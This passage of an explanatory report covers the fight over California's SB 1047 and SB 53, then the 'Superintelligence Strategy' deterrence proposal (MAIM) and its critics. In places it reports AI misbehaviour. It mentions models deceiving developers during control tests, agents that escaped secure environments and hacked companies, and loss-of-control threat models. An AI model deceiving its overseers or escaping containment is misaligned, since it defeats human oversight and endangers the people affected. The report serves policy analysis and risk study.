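OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the relevant expertise. He said states would compete with those agencies for the few available specialists, and companies would face a patchwork of laws.

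Lofgren and Eshoo made the same case with some reluctance. They had often defended California's laws against federal override, for example on privacy, but thought this subject belonged to Congress. They and six other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

The sponsors answered that Congress was free to pass its own law and override California's. SB 1047 expressly did not apply where federal law preempted it, so the disagreement was about what should happen until Congress acted. Anthropic agreed that these questions might in theory be best handled federally, but feared that Congress would not act in time. OpenAI's letter named three federal bills that the company supported, but as OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model. They would have given the US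 AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to research computing and funded education about AI. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had publicly criticised the company's opposition to SB 1047.

OpenAI and Lofgren also warned that companies would leave California or withhold their models there. Bengio and colleagues replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. This reply is good on the threat of moving but weaker on the threat of withholding models, since Lofgren could point out that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe, an even larger market, because of European rules.

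### The campaign

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm managing $42 billion, set up a website against the bill with a form letter for voters to send. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups which claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener correctly called the claim "categorically false". The version then before the Assembly required some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made an honest mistake would not have committed it.

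The bill's opponents were an impressive group, but less independent of one another than they looked. The journalist Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that Pelosi cited Li and the House members in her statement, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and Lofgren. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna in its letter to Newsom. Still, the critics included leading scientists, among them Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. According to Fortune (2024), opponents thought the bill's language was too vague and disputed that the bill was narrow.

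Some attacked the bill's supporters instead. Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, dismissed a list of them as "EA just doing EA things". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has put much of its money into preventing AI disasters. Opponents also pointed to Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems. He gave up the stake during the campaign.

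The sponsors also had a broad coalition. In a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) counted among the bill's supporters over 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several other unions, and start-ups such as Notion. Elon Musk also praised the bill.

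The same release listed "77% of California voters" among the supporters. That number came from a survey that the bill's backers had commissioned from David Binder Research. The firm asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks but didn't mention a cost, and few people oppose safety testing on those terms. In the California Chamber of Commerce's own poll, 28% were in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats. Critics called this wording badly biased, and it was also misleading, because hardly any small start-up could have spent $100 million training a model. The 49-point gap in support between the two polls mainly shows that most voters had no settled opinion of the bill. The sponsors could fairly claim that Californians liked the idea of safety tests,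 but their poll didn't justify listing 77% of voters as supporters of the bill.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom did not mention open models or liability when he explained his decision. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

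He objected mainly that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide what to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would indeed have missed such models, including a cheap one designed to invent toxins, and the state could not have lowered the $100 million threshold to cover them without a new law.

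But this is a weak reason to veto a law about large models, since the state could pass a second law about small ones. The dozen or more narrower AI bills that Newsom said he had signed in the previous month could create the same false sense of security. The threshold was also meant to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, noted that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect", and doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader one. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quoted, blamed lobbyists. Neither offered direct evidence of Newsom's motives, but thezvi's doubt is reasonable, since covering small models would have made the industry's complaints worse.

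Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This is misleading, because the enrolled bill put its duties on whoever trained the model or supplied the computing power. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

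This complaint has a serious argument behind it, however. Many people would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models, so that a hospital or an employer would follow rules suited to its work. This makes sense for biased hiring software, where the state can identify and fine the employer, but less sense for catastrophes, because a terrorist will ignore the rules and a general-purpose model can serve almost any purpose once it is available. As thezvi argued, only the developer can act before then. Rules about uses can also be more burdensome. The policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, warned after the veto that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

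Finally, Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and that rested on an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently a study of how AI's abilities were developing. The bill partly met both demands. Its yearly updates to the compute thresholds had to reflect new technology and scientific literature, and Newsom would have appointed five of the nine members of the board that approved them, subject to Senate confirmation. Developers' test records would also have supplied some of the evidence he found lacking. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

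### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose "workable guardrails". The group's leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report came out on 17 June 2025. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any bill, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

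The experts, whom Newsom had chosen himself, also found that in the three months since their draft, evidence had grown that AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of AI systems. They drew partly on the companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps". This finding weakens the case for waiting, though it doesn't prove that SB 1047 was the right law.

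Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, his existing bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) before he added the duty to publish safety plans. The Legislature passed the expanded bill in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
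| Serious incidents | Reported to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Reported to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release or ordinary use | No ban |
| Damages after a disaster | Attorney General could sue for them | No new liability |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
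| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept most of the transparency rules but dropped those that could have stopped a release or made a company pay for a disaster. The press interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* suggested that the new bill was more popular because it was less severe. That explanation is plausible, although the interview exaggerated the contrast by saying SB 1047 would have made companies liable for "any harms", when it covered only very large ones. The 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, but SB 53 is still far from Anthropic's original proposal, which relied on liability to give the published plans some force. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can fine a company that breaks the reporting rules, but a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it faces much less legal risk.

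SB 53 also introduced a duty for developers to report when a model deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a model might give its developer false information during tests of how well its controls stop it from helping with biological weapons. Wiener's office called this duty a world first.

After the veto, California still passed a law that regulates AI by size, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous specialised model is therefore still outside the law, which is the gap Newsom had complained about. OpenAI again argued that developers should only have to follow federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade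 between states. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and it has been in force since January 2026.

The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The bill's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Calvin worked on SB 53 too, but by then he had left the Action Fund for Encode.

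## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" propose, and how is mutual assured AI malfunction meant to work?

In March 2025, five months after Newsom's veto, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors published "Superintelligence Strategy," a national security paper on how states should deal with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect the United States and China to keep each other from building it by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The paper also proposes ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The plan depends on neither California nor the goodwill of AI companies.

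### The authors and their timing

Hendrycks led, and still leads, both the Center and the Action Fund. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. In June 2025 Wang moved to Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory, which is trying to build the technology that he, Hendrycks and Schmidt warned about in the paper.

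The Center for AI Safety had already worked with Wang's company, Scale AI, to develop a test of whether AI models lie under pressure. The Center announced the test in a newsletter issue named after the paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks explained its timing in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). He said that AI was improving quickly at software engineering and science and that China had nearly caught up with the United States, so a plan that relied on a large American lead no longer looked safe. He expected officials to suddenly start worrying about AI, and wanted them to have "something lying around" when they did.

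Hendrycks also said that most of the reduction in risk would come from how the United States, China and Russia dealt with one another. He thought AI companies could do little because competition largely determined their behaviour. This was a clear shift of emphasis from SB 1047, which had been an attempt to change that behaviour by law. He still thought companies should test their models for malicious uses before release, and said this testing took about a week.

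### Three dangers

The authors worry about rival states, terrorists, and AI that escapes human control.

A state with much better AI than its rivals might gain what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls a "strategic monopoly", power that no other state could challenge. For instance, AI might help it invent a weapon that nobody else could counter. More specifically, Hendrycks said in the podcast that AI could make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers on land, or help design a missile defence that worked. Any of these would threaten a rival's "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nuclear deterrence depends on.

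Terrorists could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The authors believe attackers have a strong advantage in both cases, so even defenders with equally good AI could not be sure of stopping them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes several ways people might lose control of AI. They might gradually hand over decisions to systems they can no longer do without, or someone might release a dangerous AI on purpose. The paper presents an accident during what it calls an "intelligence recursion" as the most worrying possibility.

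### Intelligence recursion

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. It differs from engineers using AI to write code faster because people no longer choose the experiments or check each step.

Suppose a company builds an AI that does research as well as the best human specialists at 100 times their speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. In hours of work, the copies equal a million researchers, and they can work around the clock. For comparison, Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200. The copies design a better AI, which replaces them and designs a better one still. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a year would bring a decade of advances.

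These figures come from a thought experiment. Copying software is easy for anyone with enough chips to run the copies, but the pace of 100 times human speed is an assumption, and so is the idea that progress would speed up roughly in proportion to the number of researchers. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes time and a great deal of compute, and a million of them sharing one cluster would spend much of their time waiting. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that even a slower recursion could let one state outpace the others and keep its lead for years.

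"Superintelligence Strategy" is more confident about the danger than its evidence allows. It says that if people start a recursion at full speed with today's best safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". It argues that current safeguards are only partly reliable, and that engineers could not rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they wanted to prevent. Both are good reasons to worry, but neither shows how likely the disaster is. In the podcast, Hendrycks cited a much weaker claim, that people "might" lose control, which he attributed to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most-cited AI researchers.

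Later events supported the authors' low opinion of current safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A company that cannot contain today's agents has little reason to trust itself with a recursion, though these incidents did not involve one.

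"Superintelligence Strategy" compares two attitudes from the last century to explain why a government might take the risk. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. During the Cold War, some Americans said "better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that leaders in an AI race would think like those Americans and accept a risk of ten per cent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

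### Three strategies the authors reject

The "hands-off" strategy would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Governments would not require safety tests, manufacturers could sell AI chips to any buyer, and companies would go on publishing the weights of their most advanced models. Its supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. "Superintelligence Strategy" disputes this, at least for pathogens and critical infrastructure, and concludes that the hands-off strategy would arm terrorists and rival states. The argument is reasonable, but it treats several separate policies as one, which makes the strategy easier to criticize. Someone can oppose compulsory tests and still want to keep AI chips from China.

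"Superintelligence Strategy" also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop developing AI either immediately or when tests revealed a dangerous ability such as hacking. It argues that armed forces want those abilities, so a test that alarmed safety researchers would encourage generals. An unverifiable treaty would not help, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same. The paper argues that even a verifiable treaty would fail unless someone threatened force against states that cheated.

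This argument against relying on promises does not rule out a halt that states can enforce. MAIM itself would halt one kind of project by threatening sabotage. The authors also hope this threat will push governments to develop the verification methods that a treaty now lacks.

Later events have partly supported their doubts. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. But the American companies were at odds with their own government, and the United States was at odds with China. Amodei wanted a waiver from competition law so that courts would not treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Hendrycks had assumed in 2025 that company leaders would not stop voluntarily. They were more willing to slow down than he expected, though asking for a slowdown is easier than carrying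 one out alone.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the most attention to the "monopoly" strategy, in which the United States would race to build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that nobody could keep such a project secret today. Satellites would spot a huge data centre in the desert, people would notice when hundreds of leading researchers disappeared from their jobs, and many of those researchers would be Chinese citizens. Once China knew about the project, it would have strong reason to attack it before it succeeded.

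A diagram in the paper traces the possible outcomes. China might sabotage the project, which leads to escalation. If it doesn't, either country might win the race, and the winner might keep or lose control of its AI. Losing control leads to human extinction. A country that keeps control might gain a decisive weapon and crush its rival. Without such a weapon, its rival still sees the attempt as a grave provocation. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls extreme escalation the typical outcome, but the diagram gives no probabilities, so that judgement rests on the argument about China's likely response.

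A monopoly could also be cooperative, with an international consortium leading AI development as the European laboratory CERN does for particle physics. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions this option only briefly because policymakers have shown less interest in it. That may be a good reason for a paper aimed at Washington to give the idea little space, but it doesn't show that a consortium would fail.

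### Why states would hold back

MAIM rests on a chain of four claims, and the authors support some of them much better than others.

The argument starts with the claim that superintelligence would endanger every other state whether or not its builder kept control. A builder in control could use the AI against its rivals, while losing control would put everyone at risk. The argument's strength is that a rival need not know which will happen, since both are bad for it. But it assumes that superintelligence is possible and that a country could turn it into military power before others adapted. In defence of the second assumption, Hendrycks argued that doubters would have to bet that no destabilising inventions are left to find. That is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't show that such inventions would come quickly.

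Next, the authors argue that rivals would refuse to accept either outcome because states want to survive. Great powers do usually react strongly when someone threatens their nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks thought a bid for superintelligence would give superpowers a reason for sabotage, whereas AI that could design pathogens would give them a reason to cooperate, because both fear terrorists who might use it. The authors assume, however, that leaders would recognise the threat in time and believe it. Many officials in 2025 did not expect superintelligence, and a government that considers it science fiction won't risk a confrontation to stop it.

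The best-supported claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that a large AI project is easy to disrupt and hard to protect. Training a frontier model requires a huge building full of chips, with its own cooling and a great deal of electricity, and all of these can fail. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be harder there, and adding ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. A rival could still recruit an insider, hack the system or interfere during the years of construction. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

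The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI research continuing to need large, visible facilities and on sabotage staying easier than defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes from these claims that each state will expect sabotage and hold back. In an example with invented numbers, American leaders believe that China would have a 90 per cent chance of disabling their superintelligence project, and that if the project survived, they would have a 30 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence. They would then have a 7 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.7) of getting a superintelligence they control, a 3 per cent chance of getting one they don't,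 and a 90 per cent chance of spending a fortune on a project that China wrecks. Few governments would like those odds. But if the leaders thought China had only a 10 per cent chance of success, their chance of a controlled superintelligence would rise to 63 per cent, and they might well go ahead despite a 27 per cent chance of losing control.

What leaders believe about sabotage matters as much as what their rivals can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM "the default" and describes it as a condition that already exists. Hendrycks was more careful in the podcast. He said he was describing where the world "might be at later" and did not claim that China was thinking in these terms. The two positions are consistent if "default" refers only to the existing vulnerability of AI projects. Deterrence needs more than vulnerability, because a threat can't deter anyone if nobody has made or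 noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later wrote more modestly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable nations "would likely" threaten sabotage.

### From spying to war

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of severity. Each step up is easier to see or does more damage, so it carries a greater risk of retaliation.

| Step | What a state does | What makes it more serious |
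|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what a rival's AI project is doing | Nothing has yet gone wrong with the project |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly makes training fail or produce a poor model | It causes damage, but the victim may blame an accident |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | The victim knows that someone attacked |
| Physical attack | Destroys a data centre or a power plant that serves it | It uses military force and may kill people |
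| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI | The conflict is no longer about one project |

A state would normally start near the top of the table and go further only if milder steps failed. Hendrycks thought physical attacks would be unnecessary, because a state could stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. A state with effective mild options has less reason to use missiles, so "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states get better at cyberattacks on AI projects.

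Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke a crisis because the victim may never discover it, but for the same reason it may not warn the victim or anyone else, which weakens it as a deterrent. "Superintelligence Strategy" tries to solve this by proposing that states keep individual operations secret but make their general readiness to sabotage well known.

### Keeping the standoff stable

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to keep a dispute over AI from turning into a war, since rivals who can sabotage each other may also misread each other.

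"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear in advance. If both sides know that a particular kind of project will bring a cyberattack on its data centre, the victim is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of an invasion. The paper also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, because deterrence works only while each side can still disable the other's project. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The paper warns that a mere rumour of fortification could frighten a rival into acting early, so a formal understanding would help even if fortifying were too expensive to be practical.

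"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes building new AI data centres far from cities. If a data centre shares a power plant with a million people, an attack on the plant also cuts off homes and hospitals. If the site is remote and has its own power supply, a saboteur can stop the AI project without hurting the public. The idea comes from nuclear planners, who placed missile silos away from large populations.

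States also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. The same chips can run a chatbot or an intelligence recursion, and a nervous rival might attack the wrong facility. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from one another. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

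Human inspectors might steal trade secrets or military information while checking a data centre. "Superintelligence Strategy" expresses the hope that AI could eventually do the job instead, examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. The paper admits that this is speculative. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector, which is hard when each has a motive to do so.

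The most cooperative measure is a joint off-switch, which would let states stop a destabilising project together without attacking it. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions the switch only briefly and does not specify who would operate it or what would prevent one state from using it to cripple a rival's ordinary AI services.

Such arrangements can be fragile. The United States left both treaties that serve as models, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Still, each had lasted long enough to be useful, and the authors do not expect MAIM to last forever. They see it as a way to gain time while states build up inspection and trust. Hendrycks suggested that countries might eventually accept a superintelligence project if several of them ran it or they all clearly shared the benefits.

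### How close is the comparison with nuclear weapons?

Hendrycks said he chose the name largely to allude to mutual assured destruction, and he acknowledged that the two differ in many ways. The table compares them on the main points.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side wants to prevent | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for dominance through AI |
| The threat | To destroy the attacker's country in return | To disable the AI project |
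| When a state acts on the threat | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's territory and people | Each side's AI projects |
| How a state knows it is time to act | It detects incoming missiles or explosions | It judges how far a rival's research has got |
| What carrying out the threat costs | Probably one's own destruction | Retaliation, which could be mild or severe |
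| Protection for civilians | Silos away from cities | Data centres away from cities |
| Who must be rational | Leaders with nuclear weapons | Leaders with large numbers of AI chips |

The biggest difference from MAD is timing, because a state under MAIM acts against something that has not happened yet and might never happen, rather than retaliating after an attack. This makes MAIM closer to preventive war than its name suggests. The threat is also easier to believe in one respect, since a leader would hesitate much less to order a cyberattack than to answer a nuclear strike by ending civilisation.

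MAIM most resembles MAD in the vulnerability both sides share. Neither can protect itself fully, and each may be safer if it doesn't try. The authors classify mutual disarmament as unstable for both technologies, presumably because either side could gain by secretly starting again. MAIM would add to MAD rather than replace it, so a government that sabotaged a data centre would still have to consider how a nuclear-armed victim might respond.

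### Keeping AI from terrorists

Deterrence requires an opponent who wants to survive and has something to lose. Terrorists may not meet either condition, so "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes limiting what they can do. This is the paper's second pillar, nonproliferation, named after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks believed the United States and China could cooperate on this even while competing elsewhere, since neither gains when terrorists can make a plague.

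"Superintelligence Strategy" focuses most on AI chips, which it compares to the enriched uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs. Chips are physical objects that cost $30,000 or more each, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so a government can try to track them in a way that it can't track software. It would record who buys them, monitor shipments and look for smuggling. The comparison has limits, because most buyers want AI chips for ordinary business, while weapons-grade uranium has almost no civilian use.

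Paperwork can't show where a chip went after its sale, so supporters of chip tracking also want location verification, a technical check of which country a chip is in. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which lowers the limit to roughly 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than light. The method would still need a secret key inside the chip to prove that the right chip answered, and a thief who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

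Geofencing goes further than location verification by making a chip stop working, or work less well, outside authorised places. It would deter smugglers more, but a fault or a hacker could also disable chips in legal use. Tracking chips also supports the deterrence pillar, because MAIM assumes that only rational governments can attempt superintelligence, and that assumption fails if a reckless regime collects enough smuggled chips.

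The same pillar includes "information security", which means protecting model weights and sensitive research from theft. The Center for AI Safety advised in its newsletter that companies should guard weights like classified intelligence. But in the podcast, Hendrycks opposed trying to make American AI companies secure against China. He said it would take years and make the companies less competitive, partly because so many of their researchers are Chinese. He said it would also make the standoff less stable, since China could no longer see what the companies were doing. He therefore wanted security that would keep out terrorists but not a superpower. Such a level of security may exist, but a company would find it hard to aim for, and weights that one government steals could later leak to others.

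The remaining part, "AI security", covers safeguards in the models and in the services that sell access to them. A developer would train its model to refuse to help with weapons and would watch for customers who tried to get around the refusals. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this to the way companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### Staying competitive

The third pillar of "Superintelligence Strategy", competitiveness, covers the advantages a country can pursue without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. The paper recommends that the armed forces adopt AI in weapons, intelligence and command, and that domestic factories make more drones. It also recommends policies to soften the effects of automation on workers, because economic upheaval could cause political instability.

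"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes legal rules for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued that a company should not escape all responsibility when a user tells its agent to harass or hack someone, since the agent runs on the company's servers. He wanted agents to meet the standard of a reasonable person, much as SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. He accepted that this would raise costs and slow the spread of agents somewhat.

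Chip manufacturing is the most urgent item in this pillar. Hendrycks considered the United States and China roughly equal in models and data, with China ahead in building power plants and the United States ahead in AI chips. He said more than 90 per cent of the value in the chip supply chain comes from the United States and its allies, but the chain ends in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion or blockade could wipe out the American advantage. He cited forecasters who put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20 per cent or more.

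He wanted the United States or its allies to make more AI chips at home, but he had little praise for the CHIPS Act's subsidies. He complained that much of the money had gone to Intel, which in his view didn't make serious AI chips.

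## Does the case for mutual assured AI malfunction hold up?

Most critics of MAIM accept that a race to superintelligence could end in sabotage or war, but doubt that threatening sabotage would make the race safer. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center, answered several of these critics in an essay. Hendrycks and Khoja made a good case that deterrence can work without exact rules. They did not explain why one nuclear power would dare to attack another's data centres, and they only partly explained why a state that expects an enormous prize would give it up.

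Part of the dispute arises because "Superintelligence Strategy" does not clearly separate a prediction from a recommendation. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and it advises governments to keep AI projects open to sabotage and agree on rules for it. The prediction could come true even if the advice is bad. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which of the two claims the paper was making.

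### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows that the project exists and how far along it is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that the United States or China could find this out reliably. He made the case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center funds. If China stockpiled AI chips for a national cloud service, American spies might conclude that it was about to pull ahead, and Washington would attack a harmless project. The spies might also miss a new model design, and Washington would do nothing while China won.

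Arnold gave several reasons to expect such mistakes. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and better use of data, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built for far less than its American competitors spent on theirs. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to react, or from one of many laboratories spread over many sites. Spying also creates a risk, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the rival's work too.

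Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but said this was true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They added that MAIM includes remedies, such as inspections.

They are right that rivals who cannot see each other's projects will be nervous under any policy. But a state that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects, and has prepared the means, is more likely to act on a mistaken report. Inspections would help a great deal, if rivals allowed them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this part of the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten a more visible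 target instead, such as assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thought other states would resist this as blackmail.

Ordinary espionage partly solves this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja said that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can get their information. Arnold agreed but expected China to benefit more, because American spies would find Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese firms publish many of their models, which gives the United States some view of their work, but China can probably still monitor American projects better than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, even though MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries.

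### Where to draw the line

Abecassis objected that intervention under MAIM would come too late. He did not object to force itself, and opened his essay with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international ban on frontier AI development that governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary.

Deterrence usually relies on a red line, an act that triggers the response. Abecassis argued that a state must have to cross the line to reach the danger, that rivals must be able to see when a state crosses it, and that both sides must understand where it is. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. He thought the recursion would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

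Abecassis replied that a recursion might go faster than that, and that waiting for one to begin leaves almost no margin for error. A developer can also cross the line gradually, by automating slightly more of its research each month, so that no single month justifies an attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. The developer may even do it unintentionally, because a model trained for ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

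Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws, too, rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja added that if talks fail to make the limits clear, an early act of mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

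This shows that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. In these cases, though, everyone can recognise the act, whether a blackout or a jet crossing the border, and only the response is uncertain. Washington and Beijing might disagree about whether a recursion had even started. "Reasonable" works in law because a court can settle the argument afterwards, but no court could do that for the two governments. A vague line would probably deter an open, all-out recursion but do little against gradual automation.

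Delaney points out that the argument also needs a recursion to run at a moderate speed. If it takes days, rivals will not notice in time. If it takes decades, they can keep up, and nobody gains enough power to be worth sabotaging. MAIM fits a recursion that lasts between a few months and a few years, which is plausible but still a guess.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute in data centres. Other states could see these more easily and would have time to respond, but the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja did not reject earlier lines. They wrote that inspections could help states commit to them if a recursion turned out to come too close to superintelligence, so the two sides are closer than their tone suggests.

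### Would sabotage last, and would anyone dare?

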